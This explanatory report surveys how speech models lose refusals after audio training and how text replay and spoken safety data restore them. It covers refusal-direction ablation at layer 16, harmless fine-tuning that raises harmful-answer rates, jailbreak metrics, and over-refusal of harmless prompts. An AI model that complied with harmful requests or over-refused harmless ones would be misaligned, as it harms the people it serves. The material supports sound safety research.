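# Restoring refusals in speech models with spoken safety data and text replay

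## How speech models are built, and where refusals are lost

A speech model is a language model that takes spoken input without a separate transcription step. Papers also call it an audio-language model, a LALM or a speech LLM. Developers usually build one by attaching components that process sound to an existing text language model, called the backbone. Most backbones have already gone through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse requests for help with things like fraud and weapons. After the model learns to take speech, it often refuses fewer of these requests. Qwen2-Audio, an open speech model from Alibaba, failed to refuse 0.96% of a set of harmful prompts when they were written and 6.92% when they were spoken in a neutral synthetic voice, according to *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025).

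Transcribing the speech first and passing the text to an ordinary text model would mostly avoid the problem. But a transcript drops the speaker's tone and emotion, transcription errors carry through to the answer, and running several programs in a row takes time. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives these drawbacks as the main reasons for building speech models.

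### From a spoken request to an answer

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how a later Alibaba model processes speech. At 16,000 samples per second, a five-second spoken question becomes a waveform, a list of 80,000 numbers. Software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of 128 frequency bands in about 500 columns, one for every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the speech encoder then compresses these columns sixteenfold into about 31 vectors, each covering about 160 milliseconds of sound.

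The backbone represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector in its own space, so it cannot directly use the encoder's output, which is in a different space. A smaller component, the projector, maps the encoder's space to the backbone's and often shortens the sequence. The projector can be a single linear layer, a few convolutions or a small attention module. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the encoder computes $H = \mathrm{Enc}(X)$ from the waveform $X$, and the projector turns $H$ into an array whose rows are as wide as the backbone's token vectors. The backbone then processes the speech vectors like text, alongside any written instruction, and produces the answer one token at a time.

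Refusals usually begin with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the part of the network that refusals depend on. They scored each spoken prompt by the log odds that the first token of the answer would open a refusal rather than a compliant reply. Then they found the direction in the model's internal activations that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, and removed it at one place at a time. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing it at layer 16 of the 28-layer backbone lowered the average score on harmful prompts from 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1 for refusal, to slightly below 0, which is just under even odds. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector's output changed the score by 0.013.

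Part of that effect comes from wording, since the harmless prompts followed templates and the harmful ones did not. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the drop at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, still far more than at layer 8. The experiment also tested only certain directions at the projector, and silencing the encoder's output entirely lowered the score by 4.7. The speech components therefore affect what reaches the backbone, but a repair that doesn't change how the backbone handles speech would have to work around the part of the model that refusal mostly depends on.

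### Training stages and the weights they change

Training normally starts with speech recognition, in which the model learns to transcribe recordings. The projector begins with random weights, and *FireRedAudio* (2026) trains only the projector at first because its noise could disrupt what the encoder and the backbone have already learned. Some recipes then train the encoder too, as *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) does in a second step, with the backbone still frozen. While the backbone is frozen, its behaviour on text cannot change, and the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for using no text replay in the first stage. The model therefore still refuses a harmful prompt when it is typed, but may not refuse the same prompt when it is spoken.

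The next stage is speech instruction tuning, on spoken requests paired with the wanted answers. Natural recordings of this kind are scarce, so developers often run existing written instruction sets through text-to-speech software (TTS). This is normally where the backbone's behaviour starts to move, and recipes differ in how much of it they let move:

- Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, kept the original backbone weights fixed and trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights, together with the projector.
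- The *NAVER LABS System Re-implementation for the IWSLT 2026 Instruction-Following Task* (2026) trains the adapters on text alone, then adapters and projector together, with a text batch after each batch of speech translation or spoken questions.
- *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* updates the encoder, the projector and nearly all of the backbone.

The largest projects unfreeze the whole model earlier, during a long stage of general audio training before instruction tuning. In that stage, text made up half of every training step for StepAudio 3 Gen and 0.92 trillion of roughly 4 trillion tokens for Qwen3.5-Omni.

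### How refusals weaken

The backbone learned to refuse from written prompts, so its refusals of spoken prompts work only to the extent that the projector's vectors resemble the text used in safety training. Speech instruction tuning could teach the model to refuse spoken requests directly, but there is little suitable data. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a shortage of audio datasets that pair harmful with safe requests, and its developers had to construct their own. A speech instruction set made by voicing everyday requests contains few refusals, so the model is trained mostly on spoken requests for which the right answer is to comply.

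Harmless data can do damage even when no speech is involved. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned the text models LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B on school mathematics, sentiment labelling and code, and both went on to answer more harmful prompts; the paper treats this as a case of forgetting. One reason refusals go so easily may be that they are shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that they rest largely on the first few tokens of the answer, and those are tokens that every compliant training example pushes towards "Sure" or straight into the answer. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, found a matching pattern in speech models, which still detected harm internally after harmless fine-tuning but stopped refusing. The backbone alone does not settle the outcome either. Qwen2.5-Omni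 and Audio Flamingo 3 share one, yet Foo and Lee found that the former refused all of their harmful spoken prompts and the latter 68%. (The two differ in more than their speech training, so the gap cannot be put down to that alone.)

### Three remedies and one training objective

Text replay adds written examples like those used to train the backbone to the speech training data, to help the model retain its earlier behaviour. If these examples include harmful prompts paired with refusals, the model also trains directly on refusing. Developers hope that a model that still refuses harmful written prompts will also refuse spoken ones.

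Developers make spoken safety data by converting harmful prompts to speech with TTS and pairing each with a refusal or another safe answer. They then train the model on these pairs as they would on any other spoken instructions, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce the answer it is given.

Preference optimisation usually comes afterwards. Each training example contains two answers to the same prompt, such as a refusal and a harmful reply, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the usual method.

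Text replay and spoken safety data fit into a single objective. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write training with replay as the loss on the new task plus a constant times the loss on replayed data. A third term for spoken refusals gives

$$L(\theta) = w_s L_s(\theta) + w_t L_t(\theta) + w_r L_r(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the trainable weights. $L_s$ is the average loss on ordinary spoken instructions, $L_t$ the average loss on text replay and $L_r$ the average loss on spoken refusals. The loss on one example is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the target answer, so it is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The three $w$'s set how much each kind of data counts.

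The simplest way to set the loss weights is through the mix of examples in each batch, the group used for one update of the model's parameters. Suppose a batch contains 70 spoken instructions, 20 text examples and 10 spoken refusals. If every example counts equally, the loss weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose also that the average losses are 1.2, 0.8 and 3.0, with refusals highest because the model still gives them low probability. The total loss is then 0.84 + 0.16 + 0.30 = 1.30, and refusals contribute 23% of it despite being a tenth of the examples. If training lowers the refusal loss to 0.2 and the other losses stay the same, refusals contribute about 2%. A developer who wants refusals to count double can put 20 in the batch or multiply the loss on the existing 10 by two. The second option takes less work but adds no new prompts.

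Many training programs average the loss over tokens rather than examples, so short answers such as refusals count for less. If a batch has 10 refusals of 30 tokens each and 90 other answers of 200 tokens each, the refusals hold 300 of the 18,300 answer tokens, and their weight is 1.6% rather than 10%. Two papers that both report "10% safety data" may therefore describe quite different training.

Replay can also take the form of matching a frozen model's predictions, rather than training on extra examples with fixed answers. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* combines 600,000 spoken instructions with 37,500 replayed speech recognition examples, but protects text ability with a frozen copy of the backbone. The copy receives each spoken instruction as text, and the loss penalises the speech model for departing from the copy's predictions, with weights of 3.0 and 1.0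 on the model's two output paths.

### Measuring refusals

Three rates recur in the literature. The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, even when no attack is used. The safety rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a safe answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and it depends heavily on which harmless prompts the testers choose. *AOR-Bench* (2026), the first benchmark built to measure over-refusal in speech models, uses requests that sound harmful but are innocent in context, which are a much harder test than everyday questions.

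A model can respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing it. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, sort answers into refusals, harmless replies, risky replies with warnings and plainly harmful replies, and count the last two as failures. On their harmful spoken prompts, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal refused about 50%, gave harmless replies to 40% and failed on 10%. Its refusal rate therefore greatly understates how often it responded safely, which was about 90% of the time.

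Mishearing distorts the numbers in the other direction, by making a model look safer than it is. One speech model, asked how to launder money, explained how lending works. The answer was safe only because the model misunderstood the question, and a model that understood nothing would score close to 100% on safety. Peri and colleagues therefore also measure whether an answer is relevant to the question, and count a jailbreak only when the answer is both unsafe and relevant. Checking relevance can reverse a comparison between speech and text. In their tests, SpeechGPT, an early speech model, had a safety rate of 61.3% on speech and 53.3% on text. When only answers that were both safe and relevant counted, it scored 43.9% on speech and still 53.3% on text. Aloufi and colleagues instead leave out every prompt that the model failed to understand.

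The labels mostly come from an automatic judge, a second language model that is given the written question and the answer. Peri and colleagues asked theirs to label each answer "safe" or "unsafe" with a short explanation, and used a separate prompt for relevance. They chose the wording of both prompts by testing them on 100 question-answer pairs they had labelled by hand. Other groups use a classifier trained for the purpose, such as the one from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test prompts. Searching for phrases like "I'm sorry" is simpler but unreliable, because a model can call a request unethical and then fulfil it. Automatic judges also make mistakes, and the one Aloufi and colleagues used agreed with human raters 85.33% of the time. When papers use different judges, a gap of two or three points between their training methods is weak evidence that one method is better.

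### Restoring and instilling

Whether a remedy works, and how much data it takes, may depend on how the backbone responded to harmful prompts before speech training. This can be tested by giving the original text model the same prompts in writing. If it refuses nearly all of them and the speech model does not, the task is to restore lost refusals, but if the text model answers them too, training has to teach it to refuse for the first time. The two backbones in *SpeechGuard*, Flan-T5-XL and Mistral-7B, had safety rates of 2.2% and 3.9% on written prompts, so any refusals in their speech versions came from later training. The models that Roh and colleagues fine-tuned started out refusing most harmful speech, so repairing them means restoring refusals. Some backbones fall in between, such as Llama-2-13B, which had a safety rate of 75% on the same written prompts used in *SpeechGuard*.

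The distinction between restoring refusals and instilling them matters most for remedies that copy the backbone. Marek and colleagues show that a model can preserve its old behaviour by generating its own replay data, but if the backbone never refused, this preserves its compliance. The same limit would apply to a later training step in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, which uses the model's answer to a written query as the target for the spoken version. On a harmful prompt, that target is a refusal only if the model refuses in writing. Refusals written by people or by another model don't depend on the backbone's behaviour, so they can be used for both restoring and instilling. But a result from one case is a poor guide to the other, because a few hundred examples might be enough to restore refusals and far too few to instil them.

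## The case for replaying text data during speech training

A developer who adds speech to a backbone that already refuses harmful requests only has to keep speech training from weakening those refusals, rather than teach the backbone what is harmful. Foo and Lee's experiment suggests that refusals of spoken prompts depend mostly on the backbone. Written examples are the cheapest way to preserve them, because public collections such as BeaverTails and SafeRLHF already hold thousands of prompts and answers for safety training. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SEA* that safety data for other kinds of input is expensive to build, and that developers have to build it again whenever models take on a new kind.

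Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, an open speech model, on one selection of harmless audio, its harmful-answer rate on 520 spoken prompts rose from 4.62% to 42.69%. In text models, the damage depends on how much harmless data follows the safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) started from a model trained on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers and 9,000 harmless ones, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 10,000 everyday instructions. Harmfulness barely changed with the smallest sets, rose steeply with mid-sized ones and then levelled off. Speech instruction sets are often far larger (the full-duplex recipe used 600,000 examples), so a developer can't count on keeping the set small enough to avoid the rise.

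### Choosing the text and mixing it in

The ideal text to replay is the backbone's original training data, but most makers of open models don't publish it. As a substitute, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, replayed Magpie-Air, a set of instructions and answers that an earlier Llama model had generated, to a backbone from the Llama 3.2 family. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, replayed ordinary web text, which suited a backbone that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

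The text then has to enter the speech training. Hsiao and colleagues enlarge the dataset of each training stage with random samples from everything that came before:

$$D'_i = D_i \cup \bigcup_{j=0}^{i-1} \mathrm{Sample}(D_j,\; s|D_i|)$$

Here $D_i$ is the data for stage $i$, $D_0$ is the original text data, and $s$ is the sampling ratio, which they set to 0.005. A second stage with 200,000 examples would gain 1,000 written instructions from $D_0$ and 1,000 examples from the first stage. Chou and colleagues instead make each batch text-only with probability 0.2. That is a far larger share, and neither paper tests whether its choice is the best one.

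Replay probably has to continue until training ends. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Mistral and Llama text models on code generation, German summarisation and science questions, in all six possible orders. Without replay, both models gave harmful answers more often after training than before, and the result depended largely on which task came last. In speech training the last task is usually spoken conversation or question answering, so replaying text only during the earlier recognition stage may do little for the finished model.

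### The replay loss as a distance from the original model

Replay holds the model's predictions on old text in place while the model learns from speech. Marek and colleagues measure how far those predictions have moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. Let $p_0$ be the original backbone, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $x$ a piece of text. Then

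$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[\log p_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}$ is an average over texts that the original model would generate. The first term contains no trainable weights, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average negative log-probability that the new model gives to those texts, which is the ordinary next-token loss. A developer can therefore have the original model generate text, train on that text in the usual way, and on average move the weights just as if the training minimised the divergence itself.

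Suppose that the original model, given a harmful written prompt, refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and that partway through speech training both probabilities are 0.5. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose nine of ten answers from the original model are refusals. The new model gives each kind of answer a probability of 0.5, so the average loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Subtracting the fixed first term, which is 0.33 here, leaves about 0.37 again.

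The two methods agree only on average. Next-token training treats each sampled answer as the only right one, so one example in ten pushes the model towards complying, and a small batch may contain too many of these or none. Penalising the KL divergence directly uses both probabilities at once and gives a steadier signal, but it requires running a frozen copy of the original model or storing its predictions. Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter text model on general text and then on mathematics. The model forgot least with the KL penalty and slightly more with next-token replay. With low-rank adapters, which developers sometimes treat as sufficient protection against forgetting, it learned less of the mathematics and forgot more.

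### Original data or the model's own outputs

The derivation requires text from the original model. Next-token training on text from elsewhere pulls the model towards that source, which may differ from the original model. Marek and colleagues saw this when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write code in Verilog, a hardware description language. Meta has not released Llama 3's pretraining data, so they tested replay with the model's own samples and with data from OLMo 3, another developer's model. With a KL penalty, the two worked equally well and almost eliminated forgetting. With the next-token loss, the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Hsiao and colleagues' choice of Magpie-Air is therefore sensible, since the dataset's answers come from a model closely related to their backbone.

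A model's own samples do not necessarily include refusals. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama with only the start-of-text token, and the samples they print begin with the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Text like this protects general knowledge, which is what they measured, but it gives the model few occasions to refuse. To replay refusals, a developer needs harmful prompts for the model to answer. *GR-SAP* (2026) has the text model synthesise its own safety data, then filters the prompts and revises the answers before mixing them into fine-tuning. This preserved safety better than open safety datasets did, and about as well as the original alignment data.

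Developers can also combine original training data with data the model generates. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a text model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data NVIDIA has published. The training mix includes 15,000 examples from that data and about 10,000 answers and reasoning traces generated by Nemotron, which together make up 22% of the examples. The original data repeats part of the model's earlier training, while the generated data can target the abilities the developer most wants to keep, which for Drayson were conversation, instruction following and reasoning.

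Neither source helps much if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a very small model on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter, which brought it close to its storage limit. It could then learn Spanish only by losing English, even with a KL penalty. Larger models trained on less text kept both languages. Developers sometimes train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to deploy, so a compact speech assistant could reach this limit.

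### Replay against merging and adapter scaling

Hsiao and colleagues ran the most direct test of replay in speech training. They took the language part of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, added 10,000 speech tokens to its vocabulary, and trained it to transcribe speech, then to produce speech, then to answer spoken questions aloud. They compared replay with two alternatives that need no old data. Model merging averages the weights saved after different stages, including the original weights. Adapter scaling weakens the low-rank adapters at inference by lowering their scaling factor α from its training value of 16.

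The table shows percentage accuracy on LLaMA-Questions, one of their three question sets, and on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow written instructions such as a word limit.

| Training | Written questions | Spoken questions, text answers | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.0 | – | 67.1 |
| No remedy | 14.3 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Linear merging | 19.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Adapter scaling (α = 14) | 16.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
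| Replay | 66.3 | 50.3 | 47.5 |
| Replay and adapter scaling (α = 14) | 68.7 | 50.7 | 49.0 |

Replaying a very small amount of old data restored abilities in a model that had lost nearly all of them. It also helped the model with spoken questions, even though the replayed instructions were written. Advocates of replay hope refusals will transfer from text to speech in the same way. However, the alternatives were not tested well. The merged model took 90% of its weight from the final stage and only 2% from the original, and the adapters stayed close to full strength. A merge that gave more weight to the earlier stages might have preserved more of the model's abilities.

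The experiment measured question answering and instruction following, but not refusals. Instruction following is probably more similar to refusal, because both concern how a model responds more than what it knows. Replay recovered only 66% of the loss on IFEval, which tests instruction following, compared with 93% of the accuracy lost on written LLaMA-Questions. The model forgot the most when it learned to produce speech. Many speech models answer in text and skip that stage, so they may have much less to recover.

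### Forgetting and misalignment

A speech model can keep its behaviour in text and still behave differently when it hears the same words. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, separate the two problems with two divergences:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{text})\big)$$

$$M = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{speech})\big)$$

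$F$ is forgetting, or how much the new model has changed from the original on written input. $M$ is misalignment, the difference between the new model's predictions for written input and for equivalent input that contains speech. A KL penalty on replayed text reduces $F$ directly but has no term for $M$.

Cuervo and colleagues trained many versions of a speech model on Qwen2.5-3B, varying the loss and the amount of data, and tested how well two divergences, misalignment and forgetting, predicted accuracy on spoken tests of knowledge and reasoning. Misalignment alone explained 75% of the variation in accuracy between versions. Forgetting alone explained 46%, but most of that overlapped with what misalignment explained. Once they accounted for misalignment, forgetting explained only about 5% of the remaining variation.

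Published models show the same split. Qwen2-Audio scored only 2.2 points below its backbone on text versions of the tests, but 17.8 points below on spoken versions. For GLM-4-Voice, which also produces speech, the gaps were 13.6 and 20.1 points. Replay could therefore restore much more in GLM-4-Voice than in Qwen2-Audio. If refusals follow the same pattern, this is a serious problem for the replay view. In the speaker-emotion tests, Qwen2-Audio already refused nearly every written prompt, so preserving its written refusals better could not have closed the gap between written and spoken refusals.

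Results from Chou and colleagues also support replay. Replay alone recovered part of the factual knowledge that their model lost, and adding distillation, which also trains the model to match the original's predictions, recovered more. Even with both, the model correctly completed 22.4% of spoken factual prompts in at least one of five tries, compared with 77.9% for its backbone on written prompts. Both groups started from base models without instruction tuning, so neither could have observed whether refusals were lost or kept.

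Distillation can address misalignment if the original model receives a text in writing while the speech model receives it as audio. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) distills in two steps. The speech model first learns to imitate its backbone's answers to written instructions, which is a form of replay. It then learns to give the same answers when TTS converts the instructions to speech. The second step loses the main saving of text replay because it needs audio.

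### Keeping skill without keeping refusals

Replay might also preserve a model's general behavior on text without preserving its refusals. The replay loss is averaged over all the text the developer includes, and general text contains few harmful requests. Suppose one replayed prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the probability of refusing it falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The divergence on that prompt is about 1.76, but it adds less than 0.002 to the average. A model could therefore lose almost all its refusals while barely changing the replay loss.

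*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned the text model Qwen2.5 on a series of tasks and found an average harmful-answer rate of 36.7%. Adding a KL penalty lowered the rate to 33.5%, and training on a random selection of the data lowered it to 31.1%. Leaving out the examples with the largest gradients, which would have changed the model most, lowered it to 10.2%.

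There is a little evidence that replay can preserve refusals even when the data isn't chosen for safety. None of the replay data in Drayson's recipe was chosen for safety, yet with reasoning switched off, Jupiter-N completed 73.4% of the malicious tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark, compared with 78.6% for Nemotron, the model it started from. But Drayson doesn't report AgentHarm results for a version trained without replay, and Nemotron already completed most of the tasks, so further training had few refusals to remove.

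The better answer to the objection is to replay safety examples deliberately. If harmful prompts make up 5% of the replayed text instead of 0.1%, the same collapse adds about 0.09 to the average loss, so reducing the loss also discourages the collapse. *Unforgotten Safety* does this for text models, with safety examples equal to 5% of the new task's data. One method it tests, Dark Experience Replay, trains the model on old examples and also trains it to match the scores that the earlier model gave to each possible token. Models trained this way gave far fewer harmful answers than those trained with plain fine-tuning, but they refused up to 16.1% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Plainly fine-tuned models refused at most 1.3% of these prompts, but they complied with most prompts of any kind.

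Deliberate replay meets the objection about skill and refusal. It does nothing about misalignment, because the examples are still written.

### Safety training from text alone

No published experiment seems to have trained the same speech model with and without written safety examples in the speech tuning mix and then compared how often it refused spoken prompts. An ablation in *SpeechGuard* comes close, but it replayed spoken instructions. The closest evidence using written examples comes from two baselines by Lu and colleagues, who trained a finished speech model, Qwen2-Audio, on 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless written examples, once with SFT and once with DPO. These baselines test whether written examples can restore refusals after speech training, whereas replay is meant to prevent their loss during it.

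Their own method, SEA, also starts from written safety data but creates a substitute for the audio. For each harmful prompt it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrase, labels it an activity or a product, and rewrites the prompt so that it mentions only "this activity" or "this product".
2. The speech encoder processes a silent recording, and its output becomes the starting point for a set of adjustable vectors.
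3. With the whole model frozen, gradient updates change these vectors until the model, asked to describe the audio, reports the harmful phrase. A second question, about style, adds variety.
4. The finished vectors, the rewritten prompt and the original safe answer form one training example, which goes into SFT or DPO with the encoder bypassed.

Nobody could listen to the result, but the model responds as if it had heard the phrase. The search succeeded for 98% of examples on Qwen2-Audio and took 12 seconds per example on one consumer graphics card, or about ten hours for all 3,000. When Lu and colleagues reworded their question about the content, the model still reported the phrase 97% of the time.

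The table gives harmful-answer rates in per cent and spoken-conversation scores out of 10 from AIR-Bench, a general test of audio models.

| Training | Written prompts | Spoken prompts | Harmful phrase spoken, rest written | Speech chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 7.70 | 24.06 | 5.47 |
| Text SFT | 5.05 | 4.82 | 21.40 | 5.58 |
| Text DPO | 6.58 | 4.85 | 18.87 | 5.58 |
| SEA with SFT | 3.31 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 4.87 |
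| SEA with DPO | 7.71 | 4.61 | 3.16 | 5.57 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written examples cut harmful answers to fully spoken prompts by 37%, compared with 66% for written prompts, without making the model worse at conversation. Unlike in the speaker-emotion tests, the untrained model did worse in writing than in speech, but the prompts and judges were also different. Lu and colleagues count any answer that isn't unsafe as a success, even if the model misunderstood the question.

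Text training nearly failed when the harmful phrase was in the recording and the rest of the request was in writing, and SEA made its largest gains there. But SEA's training examples have exactly that form, so the test favours it. On fully spoken prompts, SEA with SFT halved text SFT's rate, while SEA with DPO was barely better than text DPO.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* that SEA lowers speech chat performance on AIR-Bench, but they were reviewing earlier work and did not run SEA themselves. Lu and colleagues' published scores support this claim for SFT, where the score fell from 5.47 to 4.87, but not for DPO, where it rose slightly. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend DPO, although its gain on spoken prompts is smaller.

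SEA is designed partly for kinds of input that lack good generators. Good speech generators have existed for years, so a developer can also run the same written prompts through TTS and train on audio that a person can listen to and check.

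## The case for voicing harmful prompts and training on refusals

Advocates of spoken safety data argue that a model should learn to refuse from the kind of input it will receive. A spoken request reaches the backbone as different vectors from a typed one, and usually as more of them. In Phi-4-Multimodal each vector covers 80 milliseconds of audio, so a four-second question becomes 50 vectors, while the same question typed might take 15. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that speech and text occupy different spaces inside the model, even though the speech encoder came from a well-trained recognition system. Microsoft used about two million hours of transcribed speech to bring those spaces closer together before it taught the model to follow spoken instructions.

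How well written safety training protects spoken requests depends on misalignment. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the model refuses a harmful prompt in writing and $q_s$ the probability that it refuses the same prompt in speech. Let $M$ be the misalignment in the model's answers to that prompt. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the difference:

$$|q_t - q_s| \le \sqrt{M/2}$$

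If $q_t$ is 0.99 and $M$ is 0.02, the model is guaranteed to refuse the spoken prompt at least 89% of the time. If $M$ is 0.5, the guarantee drops to 49%. Training on more written refusals can push $q_t$ towards 1 but may not reduce $M$. Training on refusals of spoken prompts raises $q_s$ directly.

In some models, ordinary text replay could not help. Microsoft froze the backbone of Phi-4-Multimodal and gave speech its own low-rank adapter, which is inactive when the input is only text. Replayed text would therefore pass only through frozen weights. The adapter has to learn refusals from audio unless a developer routes text through it.

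Training on spoken harmful prompts requires someone to produce the audio. The model may also learn to associate refusals with whatever the recordings have in common, such as a handful of synthetic voices.

### From a written prompt to a spoken example

Developers rarely publish a full recipe for spoken safety data, but several reports describe part of one. A written safety set might contain the prompt "How do I forge Dr. Hall's signature on a 3-day sick note?"

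The developer first has to decide whether the prompt belongs in the set. Peri and colleagues gave 390 candidate test questions to two leading language models and kept the 180 that both declined to answer. The forgery question would probably pass this filter, while a question about something legal in some countries might not. The set also needs to cover many kinds of harm. Aloufi and colleagues found that speech models refuse requests about drug abuse, financial crime and privacy violations more often than other harmful requests, and suggest that safety training may have given those categories more weight. Prompts used in training should not be reused for testing. *SARSteer* draws on two existing safety benchmarks, AdvBench and FigStep, so a model trained on its recordings needs to be tested on different prompts.

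Some prompts make no sense when read aloud, such as those containing code or a table. For its synthetic speech data, Meta chose fairly short prompts with a simple structure and no symbols, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). When Microsoft voiced questions about images, it left out datasets whose questions were unsuitable for speech. The forgery prompt would pass these filters, but the software still has to read "Dr." as "doctor" rather than "drive", and "3-day" as "three-day". Filtering prompts this way tilts a spoken set towards short, blunt questions. The 160,000 recordings that Peri and colleagues made last 150 hours, or 3.4 seconds each on average. Data like this includes few examples of people who build up slowly to a harmful request.

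Human voices would be the most realistic choice, but they are hard to get. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, recruited 52 researchers to record harmful and stereotyped statements for a benchmark called RedVox. Only half agreed to the public release of their recordings. In a later questionnaire, 61.5% said they were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of their own voice that contained harmful content, and most felt more responsible for words they had spoken than for words they had written. TTS avoids this problem. Microsoft generated its spoken questions with a zero-shot system, which can imitate a new voice from a short sample, so adding voices takes little work. Generating 5,000 prompts of average length in each of four voices would give a developer about 19 hours of audio, though still only 5,000 different requests.

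The TTS system must also read harmful text aloud without refusing. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025), Google's conventional TTS engine and ByteDance's IndexTTS voiced harmful sentences without any safety check, whereas systems built on audio-language models often refused. A conventional engine is therefore more reliable here. If a newer system replied to the forgery prompt with a spoken apology and nobody noticed, the training set would pair a refusal with that apology instead of with the harmful request.

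An intelligibility check catches such cases. The developer transcribes each recording with speech recognition and compares the transcript with the original text. The usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of added words and $N$ the number of words in the original. Microsoft filtered its spoken questions about images this way. The forgery question has 13 words when "three" and "day" count separately, so one wrong word gives an error rate of 7.7%. The measure treats all words alike, which is a weakness for safety data. If an unclear recording makes "forge" sound like "find", the recording might still pass a 10% threshold, and the model would learn to refuse a harmless question about finding a signature. A developer could avoid this by requiring the words that make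 a prompt harmful to be transcribed correctly.

Finally, each harmful prompt needs an answer for the model to learn. One of the models that Peri and colleagues trained typically began its refusals with "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance with illegal activities" and went on to explain the law and the likely consequences. Stock reasons like this can be wrong. When asked how to persuade people to invest in a gambling scheme, the same model described gambling as illegal, though it is legal in many places. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares text models fine-tuned on a refusal followed by its reasons with models fine-tuned on the reasons alone, to find out which refuse fewer harmless requests. For the forgery prompt, a target answer with both a refusal and a reason might be "I can't help you forge a signature, because that would be fraud. If you're too ill to work, a doctor can write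 you a genuine note."

The backbone can also write the answers. Meta took 60,000 hours of recordings from its speech recognition data, gave Llama 3 the transcripts, and used its replies as the targets for the spoken versions. This is cheap and keeps the style consistent, but for harmful prompts it is suitable only if the backbone already refuses them.

The finished example contains the recording, the refusal and possibly some written text. Microsoft leaves this text empty for spoken questions. *SARSteer* adds the same written instruction to every recording, which asks for detailed steps. The choice may matter a good deal, since Lu and colleagues found that training on written refusals had almost no effect when the harmful phrase was spoken and the rest of the request was written. Training only on fully spoken requests might also leave a model vulnerable to these mixed requests.

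### An early experiment with 160,000 spoken pairs

Peri and colleagues at Amazon published one of the first tests of this approach. Neither of their backbone models had received explicit safety training, so they had to teach the models to refuse. They used an in-house TTS system to voice general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and safety-aligned instructions from MOSS, which gave 160,000 pairs of spoken prompts and written answers. They do not report how many pairs came from each source.

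The model first learned to transcribe 2,500 hours of speech with a mix of speakers, accents and background noise, then learned to answer the spoken prompts. The encoder and the backbone's original weights were frozen, so training changed only 27 million weights in the Flan-T5 version and 66 million in the Mistral version.

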